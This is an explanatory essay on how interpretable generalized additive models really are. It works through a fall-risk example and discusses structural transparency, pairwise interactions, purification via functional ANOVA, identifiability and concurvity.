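# Are Generalized Additive Models Interpretable? Transparent Structure and Human Understanding

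## What a generalized additive model is and what it shows

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by adding up separate functions, each of which depends on a single input, or feature, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income. Each function can be drawn as a curve, and the curves plus one constant make up the whole model. Statisticians have used GAMs since the 1980s. Machine-learning researchers took them up in the 2010s, mostly for tabular data in fields like medicine and credit, where people who act on a prediction want to know where it came from. GAMs have a settled reputation in those fields as "interpretable" because people can look at the curves. How much people learn from looking at them is a separate question.

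### From straight lines to curves

Linear regression predicts an outcome y from features x1 to xd with the formula

E[y] = b0 + b1·x1 + ... + bd·xd

Here E[y] is the average outcome for cases with those feature values, and each b is a number set by the fitting procedure. Each extra unit of x1 adds b1 to the prediction, whatever the other features are. This amount is the same at every value of x1, so if x1 is age, an extra year adds as much at 30 as it does at 80.

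Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, kept the sum and let go of the straight lines. Their model is

g(E[y]) = f0 + f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd)

Each of f1 to fd is a function of one feature and can be nonlinear. Machine-learning papers call it a shape function and its graph a shape plot. The constant f0 sets the overall level. By convention, each shape function averages zero over the training data. Otherwise, one could raise a curve by 5 and lower f0 by 5, and the model would look different but make identical predictions. The g on the left is the link function, which needs its own section.

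The formula has no function of two features at once, originally for a statistical reason. One can estimate an outcome without assuming a formula by averaging the outcomes of similar cases. With many features, however, almost no cases are similar on all of them, so the average has to include dissimilar ones. Smoothing along one feature at a time avoids this problem. Hastie and Tibshirani call avoiding it the chief motivation for the additive form, and mention "easier interpretations of the contributions of each variable" as a further advantage.

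One of their examples concerns 306 women and men who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. The outcome is survival for five years, and the features are age, year of operation and the number of cancerous lymph nodes under the arm. Replacing three straight lines with three curves cut the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 328.75 to 308.22 and added about four parameters. The curve for lymph nodes was close to logarithmic, so the first few affected nodes changed the estimate far more than later ones did.

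### The link function and log-odds

When the outcome is a quantity such as a house price, g can leave E[y] alone, and the prediction is just the sum. Probabilities need more care. They have to lie between 0 and 1, while a sum of curves can land anywhere. For a yes/no outcome E[y] is the probability p of a yes, and the usual link is the logit:

g(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, and its natural logarithm is the log-odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.197. The model does its adding on this scale. To get from the total score s back to a probability, one runs the link in reverse:

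p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

(Machine-learning papers often speak of passing the score "through the link function". Strictly, it goes through the inverse.)

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) includes a table for converting its medical models' scores to probabilities. Scores of −3, −2, −1 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50%. One extra point therefore raises the probability by about 7 percentage points at the low end of that range and 23 at the top, but it always multiplies the odds by e, roughly 2.7.

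### A worked example

An invented model uses three features to estimate the chance that a person over 65 has a bad fall in the coming year. Its constant f0 is −2.2, which on its own converts to a 10% chance. Each shape function is a step function, constant within each range of its feature, so a small table can hold it completely. The three tables are side by side here, but entries in the same row of different tables are unrelated.

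| Age | Adds | Daily medicines | Adds | Walking speed (m/s) | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69 | −0.5 | 0–1 | −0.4 | below 0.6 | +1.1 |
| 70–74 | −0.2 | 2–4 | −0.1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | +0.5 |
| 75–84 | +0.3 | 5–7 | +0.4 | 0.8 to 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 85 and over | +0.9 | 8 or more | +0.8 | above 1.0 | −0.6 |

A woman of 78 takes six medicines and walks at 1.1 metres per second. Her age adds 0.3 to her score, her medicines add 0.4 and her walking speed subtracts 0.6. The score is −2.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −2.1, and 1/(1 + e^2.1) is 0.109, a risk of 10.9%. The sum shows that her risk is barely above the baseline because her brisk walking speed nearly cancels the effects of her age and medicines.

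If she slows to 0.7 metres per second, only her entry in the walking table changes. It goes from −0.6 to +0.5, which raises her score by 1.1 to −1.0 and her risk to 26.9%. For a man of 86 on nine medicines, the same slowing also adds 1.1, but his score goes from −1.1, a risk of 25%, to 0, a risk of 50%. The slowing therefore raises her risk by 16 percentage points and his by 25, though it triples the odds for both.

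Real software works in much the same way. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes each function as a lookup table that returns a contribution. The program adds up the contributions and converts the total into a prediction. It can also sort the contributions to one person's prediction by size, listing the features that mattered most first.

### Fitting the shape functions

Shape functions are estimated from data, and fitting them requires deciding how much each curve can bend. With no limit, the best-fitting curve for a yes/no outcome would go to plus infinity at every yes and minus infinity at every no. It would reproduce the data but be useless for predicting outcomes for new people.

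Hastie and Tibshirani's procedure smooths one feature at a time. For an ordinary numerical outcome, it subtracts the current estimates of all the other curves from the outcome and fits a smooth curve for a feature such as age to what is left. It then does the same for the next feature, and cycles through the features until the fit stops improving. They called the smoothing tool a scatterplot smoother. Theirs fitted short straight lines through neighbouring points, and the size of the neighbourhood determined how smooth the curve was.

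A common approach in statistics now is to build each curve as a spline, a weighted sum of simple, smooth pieces, and to charge it for roughness. For a single feature, Wood (2020), in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions*, chooses the f that makes this quantity as large as possible:

l(f) − (λ/2) ∫ f''(x)² dx

The first part, l(f), is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the curve fits the data. In the second part, f'' is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, so the integral measures the curve's total bending. It is zero for a straight line, however steep. The smoothing parameter λ sets how heavily bending is penalized relative to fit. When λ is near zero, the curve follows individual data points closely. As λ grows, the curve straightens, and in the limit it becomes a straight line and the GAM becomes a linear model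 on the link scale. Wood shows three fits to the same 100 points, with the integral falling from 377,000 to 110,000 to 2,500 as the curve gets smoother.

With several features, each function normally gets its own penalty, and *Structured Secant Methods to Select Smoothing Parameters for General Smooth Models* (2026) still uses this setup. λ can be chosen from the data rather than by eye. Cross-validation checks how well each candidate value predicts points left out of the fit, while marginal likelihood, a Bayesian method, chooses λ without leaving points out.

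Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), the GAMs in Nori and colleagues' software package, use decision trees instead of splines. A tree fitted to a single feature divides that feature's range into a few intervals and gives each a value. Training starts with every shape function at zero. The algorithm fits a small tree on the first feature to the current errors, adds a small fraction of it to that feature's function, and moves to the next feature. It cycles through the features for thousands of rounds at the recommended settings. The steps are tiny so that the order of the features makes no difference. Each finished shape function is a sum of many step functions, so it is also a step function and can jump where a spline would have to change smoothly. EBMs control smoothness with small trees, a limit on the number of rounds and averaging over resampled data, rather than with λ.

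Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, build a neural additive model (NAM) by giving each feature its own small neural network and training all the networks together. One of their standard designs has 6,401 parameters per feature, by the count of Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022) in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*. Readers don't have to interpret that many weights, which would be impossible, because each network has one input and one output, and a plot of the output against the input shows everything the network does. Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary networks smoothed over sharp jumps, so they designed a hidden unit that can change its output abruptly and used standard methods to limit overfitting.

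Splines, trees and networks can produce visibly different graphs from the same data. The equation is the same for all of them.

### Pairs of features

A plain GAM cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature on the score depends on the value of another. Caruana and colleagues found one in a model of deaths from pneumonia. Among patients without cancer, risk rose with age, but among those with cancer, it was highest for the youngest. A plain GAM cannot reproduce this pattern because it adds a single curve for age to a separate adjustment for cancer.

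Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added functions of two features to the sum:

g(E[y]) = f0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

They named the result GA2M. A function of two features makes a surface, usually drawn as a heatmap with one feature along each axis and colour showing the contribution. The number of possible pairs grows fast as features are added. The pneumonia data had 46 features and so 1,035 pairs, of which the final model kept 10. To find good candidates, Lou and colleagues first fit the single-feature functions. For each pair, they then split each feature at one point to form four quadrants, predict the remaining error in each quadrant by its average, and measure how much this improves the fit. Finally, they fit full functions for the best pairs to the remaining errors, keeping the single-feature functions fixed.

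Across five regression datasets, GA2Ms had an average error 16% lower than plain GAMs. The reduction was 17% for random forests, which average many large decision trees and allow interactions of any kind. Lou and colleagues argued that a model with only one- and two-dimensional parts "is still intelligible" because people can see all of it. Radenovic and colleagues are less sure, and acknowledge that pairwise terms make a model somewhat less interpretable because they are harder to visualize.

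A heatmap for medicines and walking speed would make the falls model harder to read. For someone taking five to seven medicines, it might add −0.1 to the score at a speed above 1.0 and +0.2 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.8. When the 78-year-old woman slows down, her score would then rise by 1.4 instead of 1.1, and readers could not work out that figure from the walking table alone.

### Visible and understood

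The word "intelligible" had entered the machine-learning literature on GAMs a year before the heatmaps. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, compared ways of fitting GAMs and recommended small boosted trees. They defined interpretability to mean that "users can understand the contribution of individual features in the model". In a table, they gave linear models three plus signs for intelligibility, GAMs two and models without restrictions one; the order was reversed for accuracy. Experiments supported the accuracy ratings. With the error of spline GAMs set at 1.00, linear models averaged 1.45, the best tree-based GAMs 0.95 and random forests 0.84. The intelligibility ratings were reasonable but rested on Lou and colleagues' own judgement. The researchers added that even a linear model stops being intelligible when it has hundreds of terms.

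Later papers state the claim more strongly. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs as "completely interpretable". Agarwal and colleagues correctly write that the graphs of a NAM are an exact description of how it computes a prediction. From this they conclude that a decision-maker can easily interpret the model and "understand exactly how they make decisions". That step assumes that readers can understand the graphs. As evidence from an actual reader, the paper mentions one doctor, with whom the team checked a model of deaths in intensive care.

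Whether a GAM can be graphed exactly and whether people can easily understand it are separate questions. A model is structurally transparent if someone can display every part of its computation exactly. It is comprehensible to a given person if that person can look at the display and correctly answer questions about what the model does. Structural transparency is a property of the model, whereas comprehensibility varies with the reader, the number of graphs and the question. *Interpretability and Explainability*, a review of the field by Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), presents GAMs as an example of decomposability because their formula separates into parts. It lists simulatability, which requires that a person be able to grasp the model in a limited time, as a separate virtue.

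Without its heatmap, the invented falls model can be printed in full as a constant and three tables, so its structure is transparent. We would have to ask nurses to find out whether they would realize from that page that the same slowing of pace raises the predicted risk for the man of 86 by more percentage points than for the woman of 78.

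## The argument from additive structure, and its premises

Papers that call GAMs interpretable seldom explain why at any length, but most of them rely on the same short argument:

1. The effect of each feature on the score does not depend on the other features.
2. A graph can show a function of one feature exactly.
3. A person can understand such a graph.
4. Whoever understands all the graphs understands the model.

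Lou and colleagues wrote in 2012 that because GAMs contain no interactions between features, "they can be easily interpreted by users". Recent papers still make this inference from structure to understanding. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) acknowledges that the individual functions might be complex, but treats GAMs as inherently interpretable because people can see each variable's contribution. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes EBMs as "fully interpretable to human users" and cites the 2013 paper on heatmaps, but that paper did not test the claim on readers.

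The claims about independence and plotting are mathematics, while the claims about understanding are psychology.

### The graphs are the model

Independence follows from the sum. If two people differ only in feature j, which has the value a for one and b for the other, subtracting the first score from the second cancels the constant and all the other terms, leaving fj(b) − fj(a). In a plain GAM, a feature's curve therefore gives the exact effect of changing that feature on anybody's score.

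Lou and colleagues used data on the strength, age and ingredients of 1,030 concrete samples to show why curves are useful. Strength depended almost linearly on cement but followed complicated curves for water and age. A linear model would give water a single slope, which is easier to read than a curve but, as they pointed out, misleading.

The argument is strongest against the usual alternative, a black box with a separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that such an explanation is a second model built to imitate the first, and must sometimes be wrong about it, because an explanation that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary. Even when the two models' outputs agree, they can rely on different variables. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool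 that US courts use to predict reoffending, and the linear model depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS itself may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data.

Inherently interpretable models avoid this problem because, in Rudin's words, they "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". GAMs fully meet that standard. A reader can calculate every prediction of the falls model by hand from its constant and tables, whereas a graph of a random forest's average response to age is not enough to reproduce the forest's predictions.

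Reading values off a smooth curve introduces some error. If a reader can read each of 34 graphs to within 0.05, the total could be off by as much as 1.7, enough to multiply the odds by 5.5. But independent errors mostly cancel, so the typical error would be under 0.2. A printed table or a program that displays exact values removes this error.

Faithfulness alone does not make a model interpretable, since a complete printout of a large neural network's weights is also perfectly faithful. The argument depends on how well people read the graphs and combine them.

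### Lipton's three notions of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many papers call models interpretable without defining the word. He split transparency into three notions: decomposability, simulatability and algorithmic transparency.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton linked it to what Lou and colleagues had called intelligibility. Additivity makes a model largely decomposable. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives the GAM as an example of a model that mostly meets this definition, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) lists shape functions among the components that people can analyse independently.

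The inputs must also be meaningful. Lipton insists on this, as do Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*. Walking speed meets this requirement. But if a data scientist compressed forty blood tests into five composite scores and fitted a GAM to those, each curve would still be exact, yet no nurse could say whether risk should rise with composite score 3.

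Simulatability, the stricter notion, concerns the entire model at once. Lipton suggests that a person should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. He concludes that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable in this sense, because nobody could work through one with enough features. The same must be true of GAMs, since every linear model is a GAM with straight curves. Additivity therefore cannot guarantee simulatability, and the falls model is simulatable because it is small.

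Lipton also noted that the work of making one prediction does not always grow in proportion to the size of the model. A decision tree with five full levels of yes/no questions contains 31 questions, but a reader who follows one patient down the tree answers only five. In a GAM, every term contributes to every prediction, so a reader needs to read every curve to know the total.

Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Lipton's example is that training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, whereas deep learning has no such guarantee. Whether a GAM is transparent in this sense depends on how it is fitted, not on its additive form. Fitting penalized splines to a numerical outcome with fixed smoothing parameters reduces to fitting a linear model, but training a NAM means training neural networks.

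### Can a person understand a curve?

Few papers defend the claim that people can understand any graph of one variable. In *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024) propose models that combine plotted curves by multiplication and division as well as addition, and they count every function of one variable as transparent because people can plot it. Unusually, they acknowledge in an appendix that this is an assumption, "tacitly made in many works on GAMs", including papers by Lou, Caruana, Agarwal and their colleagues, and that it is too strong in certain scenarios.

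A function of one input can still be arbitrarily complicated. The EBMs in Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's main experiments could divide each feature into as many as 256 intervals, each with its own value. A graph can show all 256 steps exactly, and a reader may see at a glance that risk climbs with age. But the same reader may not be able to tell a meaningful jump at 65 from a random one at 71.

One of their experiments shows how unhelpful an exact graph can be. They simulated heating ice and water, with three features: the mass, the starting temperature and the energy supplied. The outcome was the final temperature. An EBM without pairs explained 76% of the variance, and two of its three curves were so jagged that the researchers found it difficult to gain insight from them. Their own model needed two curves and explained 99.9%. One of these curves has flat stretches at 0 and 100 degrees,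 where ice melts and water boils. Both models consist of functions that anyone can plot, yet only one set of plots looks like physics. (This is the judgement of the people who designed the winning model. They did not report a test with other readers.)

Smoothing makes the graphs easier to understand. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar attribute the simplicity of their own curves to choices such as penalizing large weights and stopping training early. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), links the interpretability of GAMs to having a small number of smooth shape functions. A careful defender of the argument would therefore claim only that people can understand a graph if it is reasonably smooth and its feature means something to them, neither of which additivity guarantees.

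### From the graphs to the model

A model is harder to understand when there are more graphs to combine. A plain GAM with d features has at most d curves. Allowing pairs of features adds d(d − 1)/2 possible heatmaps, which is 561 for 34 features. Groups of three would add another 5,984 possible terms. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) note that researchers commonly stop at pairs, partly to keep the models interpretable. They also warn that additivity can look like a "seal of interpretability", and urge restraint in claiming interpretability.

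Fitting procedures keep only a fraction of the possible pairs, but even one heatmap is a lot to read. It can have 32 × 32 = 1,024 cells at Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's settings.

Rudin cites an estimate from psychology that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. By that measure, most people could keep the three features of the falls model in mind, but not 34 curves. The estimate is only a rough guide here, because readers can look at the graphs instead of memorizing them. Rudin also reserves "fully transparent" for models in which people understand how all the variables *jointly* relate to each other. This point is harder to answer, because separate curves show the variables individually.

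Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accordingly give sparse decision trees and sparse linear models, which use few features, as examples of fully interpretable models. They list constraining GAMs to make them sparser and more interpretable among the field's ten major technical challenges, which suggests that additivity alone does not make a model interpretable enough. Guidotti and colleagues likewise treat complexity as a matter of degree. It grows with the number of nonzero weights and as a model gains curves and pairwise terms. They do not say at what point such a model stops being interpretable, and no one could derive that point from the formula.

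### Checking one part at a time

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar reply to the objection from numbers by arguing that a reader need not hold the whole model in mind, because people often understand a complicated thing by taking it apart. They count a sum as transparent if both its parts are transparent and share no features, however many features there are in total. With enough time, a reader can work up from single curves to the whole model.

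Their example is finding the range of a model's outputs for a given range of inputs. For people aged 75 to 84 on two to seven medicines, at any walking speed, the falls model adds 0.3 for age, between −0.1 and 0.4 for medicines, and between −0.6 and 1.1 for walking speed. The lowest possible score is −2.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.6 = −2.6 and the highest is −0.4, so everyone in the group has a risk between 6.9% and 40.1%. The reader can find each table's extremes separately because the tables do not affect each other. The same method would work with 34 tables but would take longer.

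How much this reply achieves depends on the task. For a plain GAM with a yes/no outcome, different questions require different amounts of the model:

| Question | What the reader has to consult |
|---|---|
| Does the curve for walking speed make medical sense? | One graph |
| Does slowing down raise or lower this person's risk? | One graph |
| By how much does it multiply the odds? | One graph |
| By how many percentage points does it change the risk? | Every graph, at this person's values |
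| Is this person's risk above 20%? | Every graph, at this person's values |
| Which feature added most to this person's score? | Every graph, at this person's values |
| Which features matter most across all patients? | Every graph in full, and the data |

The questions that need only one graph are the ones an expert asks when checking a model for mistakes, and making them so easy to answer is a real achievement of the additive form. For questions that need more than one graph, software can do the adding, but the reader then gets the correct answer from the software rather than from understanding the model.

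Heatmaps remove much of this advantage. With 34 features, walking speed could appear in its own curve and in 33 heatmaps, and a reader would have to check all of them to see how slowing down changes one person's score. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar accept that people can no longer analyse the functions independently once the model includes pairs of features.

Outcomes with more than two categories also make the curves harder to interpret, as the 2025 survey points out. Suppose the falls model distinguished between no fall, a minor fall and a serious fall. It would have a separate score for each outcome, and each outcome's probability would be e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the three such powers. A patient whose three scores are all 0 has a one-in-three chance of each outcome. If slowing down adds 0.5 to the score for a minor fall and 1.5 to the score for a serious one, the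 probability of a minor fall drops from 33% to 23%, so a reader who saw only the rising curve for minor falls would get the direction wrong.

### A reason without the whole model

People can also get an accurate reason for a decision from a model they never see. US law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit, but lenders want to keep their models secret. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents a method for this situation. It works on models made of rules, where meeting any one rule leads to a refusal. If the rule is an income below $5,000, the lender might tell a 19-year-old that it refuses people who earn less than $5,000 and are 20 or younger. The method picks the extra conditions so that the stated reason covers as few other people as possible.

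Zhong and colleagues call such a reason faithful because the model refuses everyone the reason describes. On test data from three credit datasets, their reasons never described anyone the model would have accepted. Reasons from LIME, a popular tool for explaining black-box models, described between 3% and 20% of those people. This is a fairly weak sense of faithfulness, however, since the 19-year-old could easily conclude that age played a part. The researchers did not test what applicants understood.

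In an appendix, they explain that one can convert a GAM made of step functions into rules too. Suppose a clinic refers everyone to whom the falls model gives a risk of at least 50%, which means a score of at least 0. Of the 64 combinations of table entries, only four reach it, and three rules cover them:

- aged 85 or over, eight or more medicines, speed below 0.8
- aged 85 or over, five or more medicines, speed below 0.6
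- aged 75 or over, eight or more medicines, speed below 0.6

The man of 86 who takes nine medicines and has slowed to 0.7 metres per second gets a referral. The clinic can tell him that it refers people of 85 or over who take at least eight medicines and walk slower than 0.8 metres per second. He can check and dispute those facts without seeing the model's constant or any table entry. A person can therefore understand one decision without seeing the model's structure.

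### Three grades of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that much of the field relied on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They cited the 2012 paper by Lou and colleagues as one of several that call a class of models interpretable and then optimize within it. They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in whether people take part and how realistic the tasks are.

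In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers compute a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of features in a model, without involving people. This costs little, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. Mathematical results about GAMs and computational comparisons between them also involve no people. They can show that two equally accurate models have different graphs, or that some question about a model takes too long to compute, but not how a reader would interpret the graphs.

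In human-grounded evaluation, people do simplified tasks, and they need not be experts. They might be asked which of two explanations is better, but this measures their opinion of a display more than their understanding of it. Forward simulation is more demanding because people see an explanation and an input and have to work out the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and have to say what would change it. An experimenter could show people the falls tables and ask what would bring the 78-year-old woman's predicted risk below 10%. One correct answer is going from six medicines to four. Such experiments measure comprehension directly, but they don't show whether comprehension improves anyone's decisions at work.

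Application-grounded evaluation tests that by having experts do their real job, or part of it, with the model. It is expensive, and its results may not carry over to other jobs. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the explanation people need depends on their expertise, how much time they have, and whether they are asking about one case or general patterns. Graphs that help a data scientist over an afternoon might not help a nurse who has two minutes at a bedside. They also recommend comparing the model's explanations with ones that people produce. For the falls model, some nurses could decide on referrals using the three tables while others use a colleague's written reasons, and evaluators could then compare how many falls each group failed to anticipate.

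## Whether the graphs are uniquely determined

Two analysts can print different graphs for models that give every patient the same score, although the argument from additive structure assumes that a model has only one set of graphs. The analysts may have divided the same function into terms differently, or they may have different functions that give the same scores for everyone in the data but would give different scores for other people. Statisticians call a term identifiable if the available information leaves only one possibility for it.

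### Constants

Without the centring convention, someone could add 0.4 to every entry in the medicines table of the falls model and lower the constant by 0.4. The entry for five to seven medicines would then be 0.8 instead of 0.4, so medicines would replace walking speed as the largest item in the 78-year-old woman's score.

Zhang and colleagues call this the most salient type of nonidentifiability. With centring, a plain GAM has exactly one set of curves if every combination of feature values can occur. The model's outputs for two people who differ only in walking speed determine the difference between two points on the walking curve, and centring determines the curve's height.

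A curve's height still depends on which population the data came from. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, consider f = x1 + x2 in two populations. Both features average zero in the first population, while x1 averages μ in the second. The centred term for x1 is x1 in the first and x1 − μ in the second, although the function is the same. Anyone comparing curves from two hospitals should therefore compare their shapes and ignore their heights.

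### Trading between curves and heatmaps

Pairwise terms create a more serious ambiguity, because they can change a curve's shape. *SCAN* (2026), which presents a neural method for fitting models with high-order terms, has a two-line example:

f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2

f = −x1 + x2 + x1·(x2 + 2)

Both versions are the same function. The line for x1 slopes up in the first and down in the second, and the heatmap offsets the difference. Centring the terms would not change either slope.

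The product of two yes/no features shows where the ambiguity comes from. Let x1 be 1 for people who take sleeping pills and x2 be 1 for people who have stairs at home, and suppose that a model adds one point to the score of people with both. This is f = x1·x2. An analyst can show it as a heatmap alone, with a 1 in one cell, a 0 in the other three and two flat curves. Now let p be the proportion of people who take sleeping pills and q the proportion who have stairs, and assume that the two are independent. Writing x1 as p + (x1 − p) and x2 as q + (x2 − q), and multiplying out, gives

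x1·x2 = pq + q(x1 − p) + p(x2 − q) + (x1 − p)(x2 − q)

The four parts are a constant, a curve for pills, a curve for stairs and a heatmap. Pills add one point for people with stairs and nothing for people without, so their average effect is q, the share of people with stairs. This is also the slope of the pills curve. In the table, half the people in each of two towns take pills, but the towns have different housing.

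| Term | Half have stairs (q = 0.5) | Nine in ten have stairs (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Pills curve: no, yes | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.45, +0.45 |
| Stairs curve: no, yes | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.45, +0.05 |
| Heatmap: neither | +0.25 | +0.45 |
| Heatmap: pills only | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Heatmap: stairs only | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Heatmap: both | +0.25 | +0.05 |

In both columns, the terms add up to 1 for someone with both features and 0 for everyone else, so the model is the same. But the slope for pills is 0.5 in one town and 0.9 in the other. If we measure a term's importance by its share of the variance in the score, the pills curve rises from a third to 82% and the heatmap falls from a third to 9%.

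*The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) describes a test for the interaction that uses only the model's scores. Take two people and swap their values of one feature. In a plain GAM, their two scores have the same total before and after the swap, because the same entries have gone to different people. Here, the scores of someone with both features and someone with neither total 1. If they swap their answers about pills, one has only stairs, the other has only pills, and the total is 0. This change shows that the interaction is present however the terms are arranged. The ambiguity is in how much of the joint effect appears in the curves.

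*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes models that avoid averaging by drawing several curves for a feature. In its example of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. Sleeping pills would have a flat line for homes without stairs and a one-point step for homes with them, whatever the value of q. This still leaves a choice, because an analyst could equally give stairs two curves and pills one. The fitting procedure keeps whichever split brings the model closer to a more complex reference model.

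### Functional ANOVA and purification

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) is a convention for picking one version. It requires every row and column of a heatmap to average zero, with each cell weighted by the share of people in it. Curves must average zero too. As Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, each term then keeps only what a function of fewer of its features cannot express. For the sleeping pills, this convention selects the version with slope q.

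Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, turned the convention into an algorithm for models made of step functions, such as EBMs. They call it purification:

1. For each row of a heatmap, compute the weighted average of the cells. Subtract it from those cells and add it to the row feature's curve at that value.
2. Do the same for each column and the column feature's curve.
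3. Repeat both steps until every row and column averages zero, since correcting the columns can disturb the rows.
4. Move each curve's average into the constant.

Each step adds to one term exactly what it subtracts from another, so no score changes. In the town where nine in ten have stairs, the algorithm might start with the whole score in the heatmap. The row for people on pills contains 0 and 1, with weights 0.1 and 0.9. The algorithm moves the row's average, 0.9, to the pills curve, which leaves −0.9 and 0.1 in the row. The other row is all zeros. The columns now average −0.45 and 0.05, and the algorithm moves these averages to the stairs curve. Both rows still average zero, so the heatmap is finished. Moving the pills curve's average of 0.45 into the constant gives the right-hand column of the table.

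One pass was enough because the features were independent. Lengerich and colleagues proved that, in general, the amount left to move at least halves with each iteration. The result does not depend on the order of the rows or columns, and it is unique for a fixed weighting that gives every cell some weight. EBM training now includes purification, according to Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models*.

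Purification can change the graphs a great deal. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on California house prices, and the heatmap for latitude and longitude showed the highest prices in the Pacific Ocean. These ocean values came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco on the latitude and longitude effects, and they disappeared after purification. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the curve for age but visibly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a blood measurement that takes part in many interactions. It did so even though the GA2M algorithm fits curves before heatmaps to keep single-feature effects out of the heatmaps. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals because they now contained noise that the heatmaps had concealed.

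The weighting remains a choice. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights for all cells, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. In models that imitated COMPAS, the strength of the single-feature effects varied considerably with the weighting. They regard the true distribution of the data as the correct weighting, but that distribution is seldom known. SCAN weights cells by the product of the features' separate frequencies, which treats the features as independent even when hardly anyone with stairs takes sleeping pills. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) also acknowledges that the decomposition depends on the chosen distribution.

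Equal weights count feature combinations that never occur, where a flexible model's output may be nonsense, which is a good reason to take the weights from the data instead. But weights from the data make the graphs change with the population, as they did for the two towns. Quintero and colleagues proved, for features with discrete values and under some smoothness conditions, that a decomposition is always safe for comparing two populations only if it ignores how the features are distributed. Weights from the data seem the better default for describing one hospital's patients. To compare hospitals, an analyst could purify both models with the same weights, and should state which weights they used.

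The result of functional ANOVA also depends on the scale chosen for the model's output. Lengerich and colleagues point out that x1·x2 contains an interaction, while its logarithm, log x1 + log x2, contains none. Likewise, the falls model has no interactions on the log-odds scale but has them on the probability scale, so whether two features interact depends on the link function.

Shapley values do not offer an independent answer. They are a popular method for explaining single predictions of any model, and they divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the features. Computing them requires a rule for what the model would predict from only some of the features. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) proved that the admissible rules correspond one-to-one with the ways of dividing the function into terms, so choosing a rule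 amounts to choosing a convention for that division.

In a model with pairs, a feature's Shapley value is its own curve's contribution plus half the contribution of each heatmap it appears in. For someone who has stairs and takes pills, the value for pills is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 in the first town and 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475 in the second. The value for stairs falls from 0.375 to 0.075. For a plain GAM, the most common rule for computing Shapley values, which fills in the missing features from other people's data, returns the centred curves.

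### Concurvity

In all these cases the function stayed the same, but under concurvity two different functions can fit the data equally well. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) define concurvity as perfect when some functions of the features, not all zero, add up to a constant for everyone in the data. One can then add any multiple of those functions to the model without changing any score in the dataset.

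Suppose a clinic records both how many medicines a patient takes and how many prescriptions the patient has, and the two numbers are nearly always equal. Three models could use straight lines for both, uncentred here to keep the sums short:

| Model | Per medicine | Per prescription | Adds for 6 medicines, 6 prescriptions | Adds for 6 and 5 | Adds for 8 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
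| B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| C | +0.60 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 2.80 |

All three models give the same score to patients who have as many prescriptions as medicines, so these patients determine only the sum of the two slopes, 0.10. A penalty on curvature would not help to choose between the models, because all their graphs are straight lines. A reader of model C's graphs would think that prescriptions protect people from falling. For an unusual patient with eight medicines on four prescriptions, model C gives odds of falling more than seven times as high as model A does.

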